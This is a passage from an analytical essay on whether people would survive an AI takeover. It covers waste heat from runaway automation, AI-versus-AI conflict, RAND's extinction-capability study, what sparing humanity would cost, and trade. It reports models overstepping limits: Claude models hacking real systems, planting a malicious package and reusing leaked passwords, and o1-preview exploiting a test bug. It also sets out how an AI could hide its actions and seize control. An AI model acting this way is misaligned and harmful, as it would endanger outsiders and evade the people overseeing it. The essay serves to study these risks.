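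If waste heat grew to a tenth of absorbed sunlight, the temperature would rise by 2.4%, or about 6 kelvin, because the fourth root of 1.1 is about 1.024. Energy use would have to grow 600-fold for that to happen, which is a little over nine doublings. Balbi and Lingam use thresholds of about 6, 12 and 42 kelvin. The table shows how soon waste heat would reach each threshold if energy use grew in step with output at Binder's estimated pace for a fully automated economy, which is one doubling a year, or closer to one every two years without fossil fuels. It also shows how soon this would happen if energy use grew by 1.7% a year, as energy supply did in 2025.

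| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years | Years, growing 1.7% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 K | 9.2 | 9 | 18 | 380 |
| 20% | 12 K | 10.2 | 10 | 20 | 420 |
| 84% | 42 K | 12.3 | 12 | 25 | 510 |

The last threshold comes only about three doublings after the first. Those doublings would take more than a century at today's pace of growth, but about three years if the civilisation doubled every year. The warming figures are also underestimates because they leave out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat.

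The timing of the warming is much less certain than the physics. An automated economy could not double every year at first, because it would have to build the robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, waste heat would reach a tenth of absorbed sunlight about 13 years from the start. Binder does not forecast all nine doublings this would take, and expects new technology to transform production after only a few. The warming would come later if machines became more efficient and sooner if growth were faster.

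Solar power on the ground would avoid most of the extra heat, since Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but it would need an enormous area. Panels that convert a fifth of the light they catch would have to catch half of Earth's sunlight to deliver a tenth of it as electricity. Land covers less than a third of the planet, so people would lose their farmland even though the climate stayed tolerable.

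Six kelvin of warming would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors in the coldest regions. Forty-two kelvin would raise the average surface temperature from about 15°C to 57°C, which nobody could survive without artificial shelter. Whether industrial expansion kills everyone therefore depends on how long it continues on Earth.

Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* describes three outcomes that Balbi and Lingam consider: a civilisation makes its planet too hot to survive on, stops the growth of its energy use, or expands into space. An AI pursuing unlimited growth would eventually have to expand into space, because Earth intercepts only a tiny fraction of the sun's light. It could spare people by moving its industry there early, or by keeping them in shelters while it ruined the surface. Greenblatt and Christiano both think this would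 take very little of the AI's resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them.

Restraint by one AI might not be enough if several AIs shared power. Greenblatt notes that fast expansion would still happen even if only some of them wanted it, unless they all coordinated or the others fought to stop it. Binder describes the same problem among governments. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would still have to police every other country. The temptation to allow the robots would not fade, because a country that did so would be vastly richer within a few years.

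### Wars between AI systems

Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by expanding a few days later, but one that expands a few days before its rivals may end up with a much larger share of the universe. An AI that would have spared people in peacetime could therefore seize their resources, or stop protecting their environment, to avoid losing a war.

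Christiano's comment on Soares's essay gives two other causes, without ranking them. Weak AIs may kill many people while taking over. AIs may also want something other than as many resources as possible. They might want to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay colonising space, or just dislike humans. Christiano considers all three causes more likely than Soares's explanation, in which the AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

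In his notes, Greenblatt attributes the largest share of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. He disagrees with Christiano less than it seems, because he counts an industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate as part of that expansion. If each AI would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by protecting people, none may be willing to do it.

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, and attributes the disagreement to differing views on how easily one AI could gain a decisive advantage. If one AI pulls far ahead of the rest, any war will be short. If many AIs improve at about the same rate, there could be a long struggle between near-equals, in which small advantages matter a great deal.

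One commenter on the essay suggests that AIs that are near-equals could instead agree to divide the universe and the proceeds of dismantling the biosphere, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Others reply that coordination is hard for everyone, and that AIs could also trade with humans. The discussion also includes a comparison with colonialism, in which the colonial powers constantly fought one another but still subjugated the people they found.

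Peace between AIs would therefore not be enough to protect people, but it would remove much of the time pressure that makes sparing them a disadvantage. A treaty that slowed every AI equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. People might also survive a war between AIs. Once it ended in a victory or a settlement, the remaining AI or group of AIs could again be secure enough to spare anyone still alive.

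### An active wish to kill or remake people

Humans feature heavily in the data that AI systems learn from, so a misaligned AI might develop strong preferences about humans specifically. Training rewards behaviour that only roughly matches what developers want, so the system could come to care about a human-related substitute, such as people's approval. In one ending of AI 2027, for example, an AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything they see.

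Greenblatt considers it unlikely, though not negligibly so, that an AI would want to do particular things to the people who happen to be alive now. An AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. Greenblatt also raises the stranger possibility that another agent pays the AI to harm people, or that the AI harms them as part of a threat, which could be worse for them than death.

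The AI's plans could also sound benevolent. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes lists goals such as curing cancer, saving the ecosystem, making Earth beautiful and maximising obedience to the law, any of which an AI could pursue in a way that killed everyone. The commenter asks why, if weak motives are enough to save humanity, weak motives of this kind would not be enough to destroy it. Greenblatt replies that an AI could keep people alive using few resources, even if it destroyed Earth.

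That answer works for an AI that wants Earth, but not for one that wants to replace humans with different people. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation rather than preserve existing humans. Soares compares this with humans who decide to preserve nature but change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals, which might not recognise the result as preservation.

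An AI that wanted every human dead or rewired would still have a reason to look for the last survivor, whereas an AI that only wanted security would lose its reason to act as the number of survivors fell. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to keep people alive would be unlikely to prevent many of these deaths. The AI would have to care a great deal about human survival, perhaps as one of its main aims.

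### Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI with a reason to kill everyone might still be unable to do it. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of this question, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

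The researchers did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. The collapse of society did not count, since they were interested only in the death of the whole species. They examined three familiar threats and reached a different conclusion about each:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries.
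- **A pandemic** was a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.
- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places, such as the poles. Deliberate warming with much more potent greenhouse gases might leave none.

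The hypothesis therefore did not hold up well, although Vermeer stresses that each scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out and that none could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four capabilities:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
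4. It would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would require further action after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer finds it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Axios reports that before doomsday was possible, AI would have to become much better than it is now at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems. These abilities overlap with the second and third items on the list.

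The first requirement is reasonable for the three scenarios in the study, but it doesn't apply to every cause of extinction. An economy that used about 5,000 times as much energy as today's could make Earth uninhabitable through waste heat alone, even if nobody had that objective. The conclusion that "none could happen by accident" is about particular attacks on the present world, and industrial expansion would change that world.

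The third requirement applies only if people can still interfere. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or roughly 0.01%. The invasion as a whole killed more, but the Germans did not need to kill most of the population to control it.

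An AI in control could use any method and take as long as it liked, so extinction might come slowly, long after the takeover. It could order some people to kill others, or give them a false reason for making weapons. The Observatory points out that many genocides have shown how easily a power can kill a population it already controls, even with simple technology.

The Observatory also asks why a future AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined. A commenter replies that RAND limited its scope deliberately, and that critics who think the list is too short should offer another workable method. The study cannot rule out methods that nobody has thought of, but this doesn't show that such methods exist.

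After a loss of control, the RAND study's second and third requirements are much easier to meet, because the AI already controls the important physical systems and no longer has to hide, but the fourth is still an obstacle. According to the Observatory, the AI in the study's disease scenario would need widespread, generally capable robots. Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years once AI can do the cognitive work that humans do. Until those robots can maintain the power stations and build more robots, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working.

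## Whether slight concern for humans would keep them alive

An AI that had won control and could run its own power stations would no longer need people, but it might still spare them. The main argument that it would is short: sparing people would cost it almost nothing, so it would need to care about them only slightly. As an inequality, the AI spares people if

V > C,

where V is the value it puts on their survival and C is the value, also by its own standards, of whatever it gives up to keep them alive. The argument covers an AI that is already secure. One that is still fighting for power could have much stronger reasons to kill.

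### What it would cost to spare people

A patient AI that wants as many resources as possible would lose mainly time by keeping humans alive. In a reply to comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that such an AI could limit the delay by expanding at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slowing down while it moved people into them, and then speeding up again. Greenblatt expects this to delay the expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year.

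Delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away. If it left a year later, it would get about one light-year less far. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

of everything reachable, and a month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10^-11, or one part in 65 billion. This fits Greenblatt's own figure of well under a billionth. With Nesov's four billion reachable galaxies, a month costs 6% of one galaxy.

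How much the AI gives up depends on what it preserves. The first two rows of the table are based on Greenblatt's delays, converted with the calculation above.

| What the AI keeps | Likely delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth in a liveable state | Under a year, at most about three | Under 2 × 10^-10, at most about 5 × 10^-10 |
| People in shelters, on a ruined Earth or elsewhere | Under a month, at most about a year | Under 1.5 × 10^-11, at most about 2 × 10^-10 |
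| Scans of people's minds | About two days, if the cost is a trillionth | About 10^-12, perhaps less |

Almost all of this loss comes at the start. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, permanently giving people a whole star to live around would use only about 2.5 × 10^-21 of the total.

Greenblatt's notes suggest that keeping people only as stored minds would take a trillionth of an AI's resources. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt said this had less of an advantage over sheltering people than the notes implied, because the AI would have to round people up to scan them too, which might take about as long as moving them into shelters. Many people would regard scanning as death, so if sheltering them were nearly as easy, an AI that cared at all about what they wanted would have little reason to choose scanning. Greenblatt also agrees that a stored mind that never runs again is dead.

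### Christiano's case that few minds would care so little

Christiano argues that an AI would have to be strangely heartless to let humans die to save such a small share of its resources, and uses humanity as the benchmark. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth, or $100 million a year, to protect the preferences of any weaker creatures that happened to exist.

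Christiano thinks humans are a fair example of an intelligent species, though only one example, because any species that built a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it. By contrast, predicting that AI would like art because humans do would mean picking a question to suit our own peculiarities. Christiano adds that an AI with many messy motives has many chances of ending up with a kind one, and that training would hardly select against a motive that uses a trillionth of the AI's resources. Developers also reward AI systems for treating people well and train them to imitate human writing. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov similarly suggests that training on human data might leave AI with the sort of concern people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if keeping it alive took few resources and was completely safe.

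Soares objects that "caring about people" could mean too many different things. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness has many specific details and arose only because it happened to go along with reproductive success. If a very different mind filled in those details in its own way, people would probably not recognise the result as kindness. Soares doubts that even humans would give a young alien species just what it wanted, and expects them to reshape the species, for example by teaching it the meaning of friendship.

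Christiano replies that ordinary people who want to help somebody ask what they want, and try something else if they hate the idea. Staying alive is one of the simplest things people want, so an AI could misunderstand a lot about them and still get that right. This seems a good answer on survival but a weaker one on how people would live. Soares moved a little towards this view during the exchange, and became more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep the humans who already exist and warp them in some direction it preferred. But a drastic enough warping would count as death under Greenblatt's definition.

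Christiano accepts one important difference between humans and AI. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a real handicap in training, enough training would remove it.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Many people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers them with a calculation. Suppose an AI surrounds the sun with a shell of solar collectors. To let daylight through to Earth, it has to leave a hole. Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is

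πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10.

The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire, will not send you $77.

Commenters soon pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much. Anyone who expected a man that rich to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others objected that people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already had, not to give them a present.

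Yudkowsky's point is narrower than these replies assume. He argues that a powerful mind will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it does not have. Arnault picks the causes he gives to, so whether one gets $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to fund it. Even if he gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible uses for it. Conversely, if an AI did want people alive, the size of the solar system would not matter, because the sunlight that reaches Earth would be more than enough. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of that sunlight.

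The sunlight argument refutes the claim that the abundance of resources in space would alone protect people. It does little to counter Christiano's view, because he expects the AI to care slightly about people.

Both losses are below a billionth, but they are shares of different things. Yudkowsky's is a share of one star's light. For an AI that will eventually use 4 × 10^20 stars, the light lost through the hole is about one part in 10^30 of the total, and the delay at the start matters far more.

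The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies will build such an AI because they train for persistence on hard problems. OpenAI's o1-preview model showed this kind of persistence in a hacking exercise in 2024. A mistake in the test setup kept the target computer from starting. The model found another mistake that let it start a fresh copy of the target and have it print out the secret it was supposed to find. Yudkowsky adds that if one AI turned out to be easygoing, its developers would consider it a failure and build another.

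A commenter gives a good counterexample from the board game Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players, often gave away points late in a game and won by the smallest possible margin, because its designers had rewarded it for winning regardless of the margin. Other Go programs, trained to maximise their margin, reportedly play much more aggressively. How hard an AI would try to take the last billionth of available resources may therefore depend on whether its goals are more like winning a game or maximising a score.

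### A share of wealth, or a rival use for a star

People who accept every number so far could still disagree about whether humanity survives, because "slight concern" has two meanings. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt and several critics argue mainly about which meaning would apply to an AI.

Greenblatt takes slight concern to mean that the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people. If sheltering people delays the AI by a month, it spares them whenever that share is greater than 1.5 × 10^-11. An AI that set aside a billionth would have about 65 times as much as it needed to shelter them.

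The critics take slight concern to mean that people's survival competes with every other use of the same resources. One of them imagines a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that chooses this way puts each star to the best use it can find. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, it loses 6% of a galaxy, or about six billion stars. It therefore spares people only if it values humanity more than those stars put to their best use, and would let everyone die if it valued humanity as much as only a million stars.

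The two kinds of concern are easiest to tell apart by what the AI would do if the universe turned out to be ten times as large. An AI with share-based concern would act the same, because it would still lose the same fraction of the stars by delaying. With competing concern, the AI would now lose sixty billion stars, so if it had been only just willing to spare people, it no longer would be. Greenblatt has the first kind in mind, in which the AI still gives up a billionth of its resources after learning that they are vast.

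In an intermediate case, each extra star matters less to the AI the more stars it has, and every doubling of its resources adds the same amount to its utility. Its utility is then the natural logarithm of its resources. Losing a small fraction of its resources, say 0.01, lowers its utility by about 0.01 however much it has, while doubling them raises it by about 0.69.

| How the AI values things | It spares people if | Example |
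| --- | --- | --- |
| It sets aside a fixed share | The share exceeds 1.5 × 10^-11 | A billionth is plenty |
| Every star is worth the same to it | Humanity is worth more than six billion stars | A million stars is far too little |
| Every doubling is worth the same to it | Humanity is worth more than a 46-billionth of a doubling | A billionth of a doubling is plenty |

One critic says that Greenblatt's argument depends on diminishing returns of this kind, or on a taste for variety. Greenblatt denies relying on either, and argues that people often care about more than how matter ends up arranged. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic replies that share-based concern describes humans well but describes AI agents trained by trial and error poorly. Another critic calls it "absolutely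 bonkers" to expect such concern from a superintelligence, because a mind that gave fixed shares to minor wishes would lose much of its general ability.

A third commenter estimates how much computation an AI that measured everything in computation could give up by keeping people alive. Suppose that matter could perform 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, and that a person needs a hundred times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. Supporting one person for one second would then take matter that could have performed about 10^39 operations, which the commenter reckons would take all of today's computers three billion years. Such an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still never choose to give up that much computation to keep them alive.

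The AI might also have a rule against killing those who already exist, even if it did not think humans were a particularly good use of matter. Such a rule does not weaken as the universe gets larger. Most people follow a rule like this towards their neighbours, and would not work out whether somebody better could use the neighbour's house. Nesov describes something similar in a superintelligent world, where existing beings keep some autonomy because they are already there rather than because they are the best possible thing to create.

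Critics have good reason to say that humans would not survive just because keeping them alive takes few resources. An AI that weighs its concern for humans against other goals, and values each additional star as much as the last, would kill people to gain a very small share of resources. But critics have much less reason to treat this as normal for a mind. Humans, the only intelligent species we know, have rules against killing and benefit less from each addition to their wealth. Christiano's benchmark is also based on humans, however, so it supports survival only if AI resembles them in these respects too.

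An AI with the right kind of concern might still fail to act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work. A commenter makes the same point with a model that chooses somewhat at random, favouring what it values most. Asked once, it might pick "preserve Earth" 1% of the time. If preserving Earth took five steps and the model chose again at each one, it would finish only once in ten billion attempts. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly, know that it did, and never act on it.

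### Other claims, better humans and less patience

An AI might also care slightly about things other than people. One comment on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* imagines a distant successor of today's chatbots asking why humanity should get a planet when every earlier generation of AI models would want one too. It adds that the hominids who invented fire and language deserve one more. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for all such causes could cover about 65 separate month-long delays, but not a million.

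Rival claimants are a serious problem for an AI with a fixed budget, but less serious than they seem, because most would not delay anything. Old AI models could stay in storage, and building factories would not displace extinct hominids. Claimants that live on Earth could benefit from the same pause as humans. Another commenter worries that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would have to rescue ecosystems, which would take longer. Greenblatt thinks it more natural for an AI to care more about humans. Humans also have a special place as the species that built it.

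An AI might also care about something close to humanity but not about the people alive now. Soares expects it to build an improved imitation. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests that an AI might satisfy its wish for humans with a fake, as a plush toy can satisfy somebody's wish for a pet. Nesov accepts that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Nesov counts this as preserving the future of humanity, although it would be extinction unless the dead had agreed to it. V therefore has to be the value the AI puts on the people alive now continuing to live, which could be zero even if the AI loved humanity as a type.

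Impatience raises C enormously. If an AI discounts the future by 1% a year, a month's delay makes it lose about 0.08% of the value it hopes to gain, more than 50 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. To lose less than a billionth, it would have to discount by less than about one part in 80 million a year, which would make it far more patient than any human investor. However, Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, especially if a takeover was slow, and would be more willing to accept a deal.

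Competition has a similar effect. If rival AIs were doubling their industry every year, one that stopped for a month would end up about 6% smaller than the others. That loss is nearly four billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from the same pause. Unless all the rivals paused together, slight concern for humans in only one of them would probably not save people.

### What endangered species show

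Humans already hold overwhelming power over other species and care about them a little, so our record with them is the closest thing to a real test of whether slight concern would keep humans alive. Nesov thinks that species are in danger mainly where saving them is hard. Part of the difficulty is noticing the harm, coordinating to stop it, and living with animals that damage crops or livestock. This is plausible, but Nesov gives no figures to show whether species that are easier to save do better.

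Critics reply that humanity's record is bad. One cites the many species and indigenous peoples that others did not care about enough. Another, in the comment about the distant chatbot, says that people protected only occasional fragments of low-value land, mostly for their own enjoyment. Someone answers that national parks probably cover at least 0.2% of Earth's land, which is about Earth's share of the solar system's planetary mass. Others add that many parks are near large cities and would be valuable building land.

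If an AI spent the same share of its resources on people as humans spend on wildlife, it could easily shelter them. Wildlife often needs a larger share than it gets, because habitats take up land that people want for farming, whereas Greenblatt estimates that sheltering humanity would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Extinctions caused by neglect are more worrying, since they suggest that even a rescue that needs few resources can fail because nobody makes the effort. An AI could hardly overlook the species that built it, but it might still act too late.

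Conservation also usually aims to save a species, not each animal. A breeding population in a reserve counts as a success even if most of the animals outside it have died. An AI that treated people this way would prevent human extinction, but billions of people could still die.

### How current models value people

Researchers have begun to measure what AI systems prefer, although no experiment has come close to offering one a choice between humanity and a galaxy. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to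 fit the answers as well as possible under the rule

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. A large gap means that the model nearly always picks the better outcome, and no gap means that it picks each half the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

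The researchers asked about different numbers of people in different groups and fitted the curve U = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility, N is the number of people, and a and b depend on the group. They then calculated exchange rates between lives by finding the numbers at which two groups had equal utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. It might deny such preferences if asked directly.

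How alarming these results are depends on which kind of concern the AI has. If it shared out its resources, even a bad exchange rate would leave people with far more than a billionth of them. If it gave each star to the use it valued most, people would lose everything even if they ranked second, and GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of many people.

On a logarithmic curve, going from ten survivors to a hundred adds as much value as going from a hundred million to a billion. An AI that actually valued lives this way would have a strong reason to save a few thousand people and a fairly weak one to save the rest. But the curve only summarises answers to short questions, and the researchers did not test whether a model would act on it with lives at stake.

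Other findings are mixed. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, though some capable ones were exceptions. Larger models also had a stronger dislike of scenarios in which their own values later changed. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later implied that the value it placed on money fell steeply over short delays, then levelled off. If an AI felt the same about stars, they would lose the most value to it in the first month of delay, which is when it would have to wait for people to reach the shelters.

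Evidence from 2026 also shows what models do when concern for others gets in the way of a task. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

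Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

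Two other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, although it kept going in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

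The models seem to have had some concern about harming outsiders, since strong enough evidence of real harm could stop them. But they also had a task to finish, and they tended to interpret the evidence in whichever way let them continue. A powerful AI could likewise care slightly about people but convince itself that they would be fine in a shelter it had never built. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this tendency depends partly on training. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake, so the results may not carry over to real targets.

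None of this is strong evidence about AI that could take over the world. Anthropic's own models differed a great deal within a single year, and a superintelligence might change its goals further after thinking about them carefully. Today's models have also never held that kind of power, and their choices between "A" and "B" don't show what they would do with it. Yudkowsky makes this point about an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe, which proves little because the friend has never had the chance.

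## Whether usefulness, trade or threat would protect humans

An AI that cared nothing about people might still spare them if they did useful work, if they could hurt it, or if somebody else paid it to. Most of these reasons weaken as the AI gets stronger, though they may look more dependable than a slight concern for people because they do not require training to have made the AI kind.

### Comparative advantage

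Economists' standard answer to the fear that better workers make worse ones useless is comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to make another. The party that gives up less to make a good has a comparative advantage in it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

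| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. Freedonia therefore makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and both get what they wanted with less work than if they hadn't traded.

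If Freedonia stands for AI and Sylvania for humanity, people would always have something to sell. However, the calculation compares trade only with no trade. It assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive however little they earn, and that Freedonia can't take their country.

Suppose a hectare of land grows just enough food for one worker, who makes goods worth 10 a year. Machines on the same hectare would make goods worth 100. An AI could gain up to 10 by trading with the worker, but it would get 100 by clearing the land for machines. A market could have the same result without violence. The hectare would rent for about 100, so the food grown on it would have to cost at least that much, and a worker who earned 10 could not buy it.

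The real gap could be much larger. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre of ground, solar panels that cover half the hectare and convert a fifth of the light would deliver 200,000 watts. A human body uses 100 watts, so the worker would have to be 2,000 times as productive per watt as the machines to match their output. People are still more productive in many jobs today because machines can't do the work at all.

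The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could pull carts as well as ever, but cars and tractors had reduced the value of that work below the price of hay and stabling, so owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter. Comparative advantage applied to horses throughout this decline but did not prevent it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas, where settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land.

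### Wages after full automation

Economists have begun to model what would happen to wages if machines could do every job. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard production function with land added:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour by people and AI together, K is capital such as factories, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by s while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of s^(−c). With c = 0.1, for example, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages.

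Technology would have to double A to make up for that, and it might well do so for a while. Epoch AI considers it plausible that wages would stay high or even rise for many years. But productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must slow at some point, and after that the shortage of land and energy would push wages down.

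In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting labor shortage raises wages. AI removes this floor, because machines would keep filling jobs until wages fell to the cost of running a machine, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

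Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result about wages. In this model, people end up earning the value of the computing power that could replace them, and their share of total income falls towards zero. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, Restrepo adds that average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. Much computing power might go to work such as fusion research, leaving many ordinary jobs unchanged.

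The two models differ mainly in how they treat land and energy. In Restrepo's model, each additional computer eventually adds as much output as the one before, so the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker does not collapse. In Epoch AI's model, computers compete with farms for a fixed amount of land. That model would become more realistic if an AI economy grew on Earth for long enough, so Restrepo's result is better evidence about the early years of that growth.

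Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that most people would become much better off even as their wages collapsed, because they would also have income from investments. The worker in the example could live well if they owned the hectare and rented it out. This is sound economics, but it relies on property rather than usefulness to protect people. After a loss of control, people would keep their property only if the AI systems chose to respect it, since an AI that could take the hectare would have no commercial reason to keep paying rent.

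### Why we don't trade with ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that a powerful AI would trade with us. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, thinks the reply is wrong about ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, costing around $3 in sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes and look for leaks inside walls. We can't take most of these services by force, and we don't buy them because we can't tell ants what we want. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise.

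We cannot trade with ants because we cannot communicate with them, but AI systems can communicate with us. Even people with no useful skills might have something to offer, such as staying out of the way. If ants would leave a kitchen when asked, we might put honey in the garden for them in return, since that would be easier than killing them. Similarly, an AI in the middle of a takeover might do better by paying people to evacuate an area than by fighting them for it.

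This shows that trade can be worthwhile despite a huge difference in power, but it doesn't guarantee people a long-term role. Grace points out that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything better than people. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

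Communication does not always lead to trade, either. People can make themselves understood to dogs and horses fairly well, but mostly own them rather than trade with them. An AI would pay people to get out of the way only as long as removing them took more effort than paying, and with millions of robots, removing them would take very little. People who had already moved would have nothing left to offer unless they could threaten to come back.

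### Retaliation and rival AIs

People who have nothing to sell may still be able to deter an AI from attacking them. While the AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people can reach, people can threaten to destroy those facilities. But the threat protects people only if the AI expects them to carry it out when attacked and to hold back otherwise. If the AI expects people to shut it down at the first opportunity anyway, it gains little by sparing them.

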